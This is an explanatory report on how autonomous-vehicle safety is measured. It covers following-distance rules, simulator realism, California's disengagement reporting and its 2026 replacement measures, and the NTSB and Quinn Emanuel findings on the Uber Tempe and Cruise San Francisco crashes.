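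The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind may still be accelerating during its response time, after which it brakes with at least a certain force. The minimum safe distance *d* is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

where *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. *b* is the weakest braking allowed for the rear car, and *B* is the strongest expected from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

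Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. Because the result depends so much on these values, the paper argues that regulators should set them. Assuming that other cars can brake extremely hard makes the rule safer, but the gaps become too large for traffic to flow normally.

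A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for cars travelling along a lane, using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The guarantee covers only the car's decisions, which depend on perception's output. If perception puts the front car's speed at 22 metres per second when it is 20, the formula gives a safe following distance of 35 metres instead of 40. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car would hit it at about 23 km/h in the formula's worst case. If perception misses the front car altogether, the rule isn't applied to it. RSS can make it easier to argue that the planner behaves safely, but the developer still needs all the evidence about perception, and evidence that the brakes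 perform as assumed on a wet road.

### How far to trust a simulator

A failure in simulation is easier to trust than the absence of one, because engineers can try to reproduce a simulated collision on a track or look for similar events in the fleet's logs. A simulation with no failures is evidence of safety only if the simulator would have revealed any danger, which depends on how realistic its road users and sensor data are.

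Researchers usually check simulated road users by comparing their crash statistics with real ones. The natural traffic in the Mcity simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 simulated crashes per 10,000 km at a roundabout, compared with 1.21 real ones. It also compares the types and severity of the crashes.

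These are good results, but they come from simulated humans driving among other simulated humans. Real people may react differently to a robotaxi that hesitates or stops where no human would. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* makes this point about software updates. A simulator may correctly predict one version's crash rate, but the next version may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers aren't confused in the same way, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes. The paper concludes that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving itself. That may be true for proving an extremely low crash rate, but a less accurate simulator can still be very good at finding faults.

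The Mcity simulations gave the software perfect information, so their crash rate doesn't account for perception errors. A simulator that generates camera, lidar and radar data must accurately reproduce details such as spray and reflections. Engineers can check this by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. If the detector misses far more cyclists in the recorded rain than in the simulated rain, good simulated results in rain are weak evidence that the car is safe in real rain.

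Even a realistic simulator becomes less informative if developers tune their software to its tests. When engineers fix each failure and rerun the same scenarios, the pass rate will rise, but driving on the road may not improve as much. The Mcity team makes such tuning harder by randomising the traffic on every lap. With a fixed list of scenarios, an outside tester could change the values after the developer has submitted the software, for example by having a car cut in at 8 metres instead of 10. This would expose software tuned to particular cases, but not weaknesses in situations missing from the list.

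World models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how a scene will develop, may narrow some of these gaps. Some can generate the video that a car's cameras would record. With these models, engineers don't have to program every object and every driver's behaviour by hand. Liu and colleagues say NVIDIA's Cosmos is one such model that could help with both sensor data and human behaviour, but they think further research is needed before these models close the gaps.

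A world model learns from recordings that contain few rare events, so it might generate a convincing picture of a flooded street but get the depth of the water or the behaviour of other drivers wrong. If developers train the driving software on the same recordings, both may be untrained for the same situations. To check for these problems, a developer could keep some recordings of real floods and road closures out of the training data, have the model recreate them, and see whether the car brakes at the same point in both versions.

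## Counting disengagements in road tests

A developer can't control what happens on public roads, so it usually begins testing there with a safety driver in the car. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system ends automated control during such a test. Dividing test miles by disengagements gives a simple score, and from 2014 California required companies to report both figures. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, after the DMV decided that other measures are more informative about safety.

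### What companies had to report

For cars with a safety driver, the former rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered disengagements when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control". Each year, companies had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode every month. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it.

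Companies could interpret the word "required" broadly. If a driver took over because a lorry was drifting towards the car, the software might have coped, so the company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. In an early set of reports, Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, listed most of its disengagements as "planned". Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* points out that, in theory, the reports should have excluded planned disengagements and included the unplanned ones, which were missing.

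California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the rule is narrower.

The reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and driver assistance. They also left out commercial service, which is now by far the largest part of driverless driving in California. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026 alone.

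### The last full year and the years before

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, about 4.2 million of them driverless, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026).

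| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These miles total 4.7 million. Together with the driverless test miles, they make up nearly all of the 9 million, so the table seems to cover only testing with a safety driver.

Chance doesn't explain the gaps. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's. This doesn't establish that Zoox had better software, and the DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

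Comparing a company with its own past is only a little more reliable than comparing it with other companies. Waymo's score in 2017 was 5,600 miles per disengagement, according to a company figure quoted in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives its 2020 score as 29,945. Its 2025 score was a third lower, although by then the company was running a large driverless service. Zoox's score rose from 160 miles in 2017, according to The Robot Report, to 1,627 in 2020 and over 60,000 in 2025. Nuro's score fell from 2,044 to 646 in one year.

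Statewide totals are even less informative, because a few companies can dominate them. *The Self-Driving Car Companies Going the Distance* gives 143,720 disengagements in just over 2 million miles for 2018. Uber and Apple drove about 5% of those miles but accounted for nearly all the disengagements, with Uber averaging 0.4 miles per disengagement and Apple 1.1. A year later Apple averaged about 118 miles per disengagement, according to Claims Journal (2020). A hundredfold gain in a year looks more like a change in what Apple counted or where it drove than an improvement in its software.

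The reports were still useful. Claims Journal called them the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, and Consumer Watchdog, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, called them and the crash reports a "window" on it. A car that needs help every half-mile is plainly not ready to drive alone, however disengagements are defined. The reports are less useful for judging companies whose cars go thousands of miles between disengagements. Cruise reported 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, almost as many as Waymo. In 2023 it lost its driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, a mistake that a safety driver might well have stopped.

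### The same software with two scores

Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles. A safety driver needs to take over once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 5,000 miles on freeways. For each necessary takeover, a cautious driver also makes three unnecessary ones, and a bolder driver makes one.

Company A tests only in the city with cautious drivers and reports everything. Company B drives three quarters of its miles on freeways. The table adds B's other choices one at a time.

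| Invented example, 100,000 miles each | Takeovers | Reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| Company B, with easier routes | 160 | 160 | 625 |
| And with bolder drivers | 80 | 80 | 1,250 |
| And reporting only the 10 takeovers it thinks prevented a crash | 80 | 10 | 10,000 |

B's score is 40 times A's, but its cars are no safer. In 2025, Zoox's and Nuro's scores differed by a factor of 94. Some of that difference may reflect better software, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

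Anyone with the full data could correct for differences in routes by comparing disengagement rates on the same type of road, such as city streets. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement, but the rule required companies to report only their total miles. An outsider could see that a company had 30 disengagements on city streets but not whether it had driven 10,000 miles there or a million.

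### Why companies gain by intervening less

Robohub notes that companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubt. This is the right instruction, but it worsens a company's score by adding disengagements. A company that wants a better score can tell its drivers to wait and see whether the software recovers. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres for every second the driver waits, which leaves less room to prevent a crash if the software doesn't recover.

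Testing on easy roads is a safer way to improve the score, but the company learns less. A company quoted by The Robot Report in 2018 defended testing on harder streets, saying that "by doing so we get better faster". Its engineers see more of the software's mistakes there, but its published score is worse as a result.

A score can also fall because the software has become good enough for commercial service on some roads. Suppose a fleet drives 900,000 easy miles with one disengagement per 45,000, and 100,000 hard miles with one per 5,000. That makes 40 disengagements in a million miles, or one per 25,000. The company then starts commercial service on the easy roads, and those miles no longer count. Its test cars now drive only the hard roads, where an update has halved the disengagement rate to one per 10,000 miles. The published score still drops from 25,000 miles per disengagement to 10,000.

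Something like this may explain why Waymo scored lower in 2025 than in 2020. Waymo could also have changed its definition of a disengagement, or its drivers could have become more cautious.

### What a single takeover can show

One well-described disengagement can be more useful than the yearly total. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The Assembly's paper quotes a report on the federal investigation, which found that the crash happened within 2.5 seconds after the driving system shut itself down. Tiny rounding errors could make one of the car's diagnostic checks wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position. This would add one disengagement to the total, the same as a takeover beside a double-parked van, but the description shows engineers a fault in the code, which Pony.ai corrected.

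Most takeovers end without a crash, so engineers have to work out what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. They load the recording into a simulator and let the software keep driving from the moment of the takeover. Suppose the driver took over at 50 km/h on a wet road, 35 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulated car starts to brake half a second after that moment, at 4 metres per second squared, it stops with about 4 metres to spare. If it starts one second after, it hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

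The replay gets less reliable the longer it runs. The real car slowed down when the driver took over, so its cameras never recorded what the simulated car would have seen further down the road, and the simulator has to generate those images. It also has to predict how other people would have reacted to a car that kept going. The company normally runs the replay itself, on its own software.

Replays matter because the count alone says very little about crashes. A rough formula connects the two:

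crashes per mile without a driver ≈ crashes per mile with one + takeovers per mile × share of takeovers that prevented a crash

The California reports don't give the share of takeovers that prevented a crash, and any estimate of the software's safety depends heavily on it. In 2024 the average American vehicle was in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. If one in 16 of Waymo's reported takeovers in 2025 prevented such a crash, the prevented crashes alone would match that rate. For Zoox the share would be one in 5, and for Nuro about one in 460. These comparisons are crude, because the human rate covers the whole country and the test cars drive mostly in cities. But they show that a company with a poor disengagement score could have safe software if nearly all its takeovers were precautionary.

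A developer can learn more from takeovers by counting them per encounter with a particular kind of situation. For example, Waymo could report the share of construction closures in its supervised freeway tests at which a specialist had to step in, along with a replay of each case. This would be much better evidence than the number of takeovers per mile.

### The measures that replaced the count

California's DMV at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. The deleted passages in its *Express Terms* (2026) would have required monthly reports giving the software version and the cause of each disengagement, sorted into perception, prediction, planning and other faults. They would also have counted any deactivation the test driver thought appropriate, leaving companies much less discretion over which disengagements to count. The industry objected that many disengagements are routine, and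 the DMV agreed.

The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 instead require companies to report their miles and three kinds of event every month. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August if they took effect on the day of adoption. Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal government stops requiring them.

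**System failures.** A company must report every case in which a test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably. It can't leave a case out even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened, which rules out company B's last method. But the company still judges whether there was a malfunction. If the car misses a cyclist in heavy rain with every part working as designed, the company could call the driver's response a precaution and leave the event out of its report. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so the DMV could object if it found out. The reports also omit the software version, so a change from one month to the next may be hard to interpret.

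A driverless car counts as **immobilised** if it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. An immobilisation report states how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stuck together. Immobilisations are harder to hide because other people can see the car.

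The definition still leaves out cars that get going again with advice from a remote assistant. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly's paper. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to an unconfirmed figure from HeadTopics. If that is roughly right, the new measure would have recorded about 4% of those stops. A company could therefore improve its figures by hiring more remote assistants, even if its cars stopped as often. The extra assistants would help if they cleared the road quickly, but the count wouldn't show whether they did. Some immobilisations also aren't evidence about the software, such as those that activists caused in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the cars.

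**Hard braking.** Companies must report when a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the Assembly's paper. The report must also say what the car braked for, and companies can answer "no recognized object". Repeated answers of this kind would be a strong sign that the software is reacting to things that aren't there.

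A company could stay under the threshold by limiting how hard its cars brake, which would be dangerous. From 72 km/h, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, while one braking at 8 needs 25. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car that brakes harder stops in time and the other hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. Few companies would limit braking on purpose, because a crash would cost them far more than a braking report. The more likely problem is that the count could fall either because the car slows down earlier for hazards or because it fails to brake for them. The measure also leaves out slow streets, where many pedestrians are, and all commercial driving.

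Easier routes improve all three figures, just as they improved the old one. Companies must give coordinates for each event but only total miles for each car, so outsiders still can't calculate a rate for city streets. Companies may now have even more reason to look good, because the DMV considers their recent system failures and braking events when they apply to expand driverless testing. For trucks, *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that up to 400,000 test miles may come from other states if the conditions are comparable and the company supplies equivalent safety data. This includes some of the testing that the old reports left out, but the DMV will have to check that companies don't submit only their best miles.

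The new measures would also miss some important faults, such as the construction-zone errors behind Waymo's freeway ban. A driverless car that enters a closed lane has no test driver to take over. It isn't immobilised if it gets out on its own, and its braking isn't counted if it is in commercial service. Police could record the violation in a notice, but only if an officer saw it.

### Counts kept by Tesla owners

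Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so California's disengagement reports don't cover it. Some owners log their own interventions and pool the results online, often as miles per "critical" intervention. These counts have a few weaknesses beyond those they share with the companies' figures.

Each owner decides what counts as critical. Owners also choose when to switch the software on, and someone who turns it off before a difficult junction won't record any mistake it would have made there. The contributors are volunteers, so they may be unusually keen on the software or annoyed by it. Their records can mix several versions of the software and models of car. Most owners aren't trained as safety drivers and may not notice an error that has no consequences, such as passing a school slightly too fast.

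The counts have some advantages, because owners drive on a much wider range of roads than a test fleet does and the company doesn't filter what they record. The most useful comparison is between the same drivers on the same routes before and after an update, because this removes much of the variation in roads and driving habits.

Measuring the miles per critical intervention reliably takes a lot of driving. Five critical interventions in 10,000 miles give a score of 2,000 miles per intervention, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 860 to 6,200 miles, so a software update could double the true figure without the owners being able to tell. Even a reliable score of 2,000 would not show how safe the car would be without supervision. It would match the average human rate of police-reported crashes only if no more than about one in 150 of those interventions prevented a crash, and an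 owner who intervenes usually can't know whether they prevented one.

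## What investigations of serious crashes found

After a serious crash, investigators know the outcome, whereas after a driver takes over, it is uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Crash investigators can work backwards through the vehicle's recordings and the company's earlier decisions. This can explain how a system failed, but not how often it would fail, because nobody investigates the drives that ended well. Companies and defence lawyers also have an interest in where the blame falls, so it matters who gives the account.

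### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with only a safety driver inside. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

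| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere | Kept going |
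| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Recognised an emergency, but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, so late detection did not cause this crash. The problem was in how Uber's software classified her and predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of that type usually do. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

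The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label might have helped, because the software could predict that a pedestrian it tracked consistently would cross the road. But it was not programmed to assume that people cross outside a crosswalk.

Her positions alone would have been enough to predict the danger. The distances in the NTSB report imply that she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so extending her path in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane about 2.6 seconds later, before the car reached her.

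Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version identified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and braked in time. This supports the diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, because the engineers already knew about this crash.

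### Tempe: the brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

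If the car could still avoid the crash after that second, it would brake up to its limit. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the crash by itself. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking at once within that limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to the low 30s. With the limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. Predicting her path two seconds sooner would have helped much more.

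The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo offered pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The factory system might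 therefore have saved her life, although neither test proves it.

### Tempe: the safety driver and the company

An inward-facing camera showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

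The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It based this on the lighting, the sightlines and braking tests at the site.

The evidence shows where Vasquez was looking more clearly than what she was looking at. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the camera had recorded her putting a phone in the console. The phone itself was out of view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let drivers flag unusual events, but its log showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads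 guilty to endangerment* (2023). The investigators rejected her account of using the tablet, and her lawyers' account conflicts with her earlier statement that the company phone was on the passenger seat.

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The change removed someone who could have noticed the pedestrian or seen that the driver wasn't watching the road.

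Uber could check on its drivers through camera recordings but rarely reviewed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations managed safety without experience in that work.

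Uber trained its drivers to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and drivers said they encountered this routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the driver to deal with it, while making it easier for the driver's attention to lapse.

Uber's crash record gave little warning. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian.

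The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

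Listing the driver first among the causes is debatable, because the board says in the same report that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. If that is true, Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching. But the order of the causes is not a legal judgment, because the board does not assign fault. The law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

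Prosecutors charged only Vasquez and declined to charge Uber as a corporation. NHPR reports that she was originally charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

### San Francisco: the collision

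The Cruise car had no safety driver. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal and stopped in the road. A Nissan, whose driver later fled, hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath it.

The most detailed account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. Its appendix contains a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, so the report is less independent than the Tempe investigation.

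| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | It comes to a stop |
| After 1.8 | It pulls forward, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
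| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian about 38 seconds before its car hit her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's, but only to check whether either would conflict with the Cruise car's path. It did not account for the possibility of the Nissan hitting her. The Cruise car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her. Exponent counts the software's failure to anticipate that collision as a contributing factor.

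Exponent thinks a good human driver probably could not have avoided her. It estimates that a driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 available after the Nissan's impact. But comparing these times understates the driver's chance of stopping in time, because a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed in the same time.

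Exponent also calculated that the Cruise car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, so a driver who responded within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian could have avoided her. Only the fastest drivers in Exponent's range of response times would have reacted that quickly. Exponent's conclusion is therefore still reasonable, but less certain than the calculation suggests.

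### San Francisco: the drag

The Cruise car drove on after the impact. Exponent says an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The software no longer had an accurate estimate of the woman's position, so it concluded that something had hit the side of the car. It was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over in the outermost lane. If it had identified the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. It briefly detected the woman's legs under the car but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body slowed a rear wheel, and the resulting difference in wheel speeds put the system into a fault mode.

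Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible because it clears the road. Here, a fallback meant to reduce risk caused further harm. A developer therefore has to test fallbacks in situations where the software has misidentified what happened, for example by staging a collision with a dummy that ends up under the car.

Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal this fault, because it could appear only after a collision. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles.

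### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director posted an internal message saying that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by the time the company met regulators later that day. Quinn Emanuel found that none of those briefing the regulators pointed out at first that the car had dragged the woman. They planned to play a 45-second video with nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging, and let the "video speak for itself". Connection problems interrupted, or may have interrupted, the video in three of the meetings.

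Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video the DMV saw. The DMV said the video left out the pull-over, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise employees said they played the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators.

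No one disputes the company's omission. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. They showed journalists a video that ended before Cruise's car hit the woman, and they did not correct the story after learning that the car had dragged her. Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

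The firm did not find enough evidence to establish that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and Cruise repeated this finding in its public summary. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting, which counts in Cruise's favour. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those of Cruise's owner, General Motors, and almost nothing about General Motors' dealings with Cruise.

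The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Cruise recalled its software. In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to show why it should not face sanctions, and Cruise offered a settlement the following month. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. By then Cruise had replaced its senior management and cut many jobs.

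### Crashes with driver assistance

In other serious crashes, the person who was supposed to be watching the road was a customer. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes involving driver assistance, three of them fatal, according to its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). These cases show what happens when software and a person both fail to respond, but they provide no direct evidence about how safe an ADS is.

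The first was in Williston, Florida, where a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board attributed the crash to both the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation.

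NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a crash in Mountain View, California, five days after the one in Tempe. A Tesla Model X entered the wedge of road between a freeway and an exit ramp and hit a crash attenuator, a device that softens a vehicle's impact with the concrete barrier behind it. The car was travelling at 70.8 mph, and the attenuator was already damaged and not working, according to CollisionWeek (2020). The driver, Walter Huang, died.

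The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that overreliance on technology, distraction, the lack of a policy against using phones while driving, and infrastructure failures had combined to cause the death. The attenuator probably made a large difference. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the driver of a Toyota Prius survived without major injuries after hitting the same attenuator 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. The Prius had at least 12% more kinetic energy per kilogram, although the two cars also differed in design.

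A working attenuator would not have kept the Tesla in its lane, but it might have meant an injury instead of a death. Deaths are rare, and because they also depend on things like roadside equipment, they are an especially noisy measure of how well software drives. Besides action on distraction, the board recommended technical measures, including that NHTSA expand its testing of systems that avoid collisions with objects ahead. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged this request in its reply.

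Later driver-assistance systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* examines two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system drove into a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The driver was still responsible for spotting hazards.

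NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists the problems examined after the Philadelphia crash, including alcohol-impaired driving, limits in how the car monitors its driver, and deficiencies in how Ford implemented the system. The investigation also examined the lack of federal rules on what data such cars must record and Ford's inadequate awareness of crashes. Uber and Cruise had detailed recordings of their test cars and robotaxis, but a carmaker may not learn that a customer's car has crashed. Crash rates for partial automation systems are hard to compare if manufacturers don't know how many crashes there were.

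### The causes compared

| Crash | Software | Person responsible for watching | Wider causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Lost her track at each change of label; held back the brakes | Looked away | One driver per car, little oversight, factory braking switched off |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Misread the collision and pulled over | Nobody in the car | A human driver's first impact; a map error |
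| Mountain View, 2018 | Did not keep the car out of the gap between road and ramp | Distracted and relying too much on the system | A broken attenuator |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Did not stop for a stationary vehicle | Alcohol impairment among the issues examined | Weak driver monitoring and other problems in Ford's implementation |

In both crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS), the sensors detected the pedestrian well before the car hit her. The failures were in tracking the pedestrian, predicting what would happen to her and choosing a response. Developers could test for these failures by replaying recorded scenes and measuring how often the software loses or relabels a person and how far the person's predicted path is from the real one.

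Each crash also had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it or made it less severe. This is partly hindsight, since investigators can almost always find another safeguard that would have helped. But in Tempe the safeguards were connected. Uber held back emergency braking because a driver was there to take over, switched off the factory system that could have backed up the driver, and removed the colleague who could have noticed the driver's inattention. Each decision had a practical reason, and a developer who assessed them one at a time could have accepted all three by assuming each time that the driver was watching the road.

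## Relying on a person to watch

Like Uber, other developers count on people to correct their software, whether those people are car owners using driver assistance, paid safety drivers or remote assistants. In each case, the developer assumes that the person will usually prevent a software error from doing harm. That assumption needs its own evidence, just as the brakes and cameras do.

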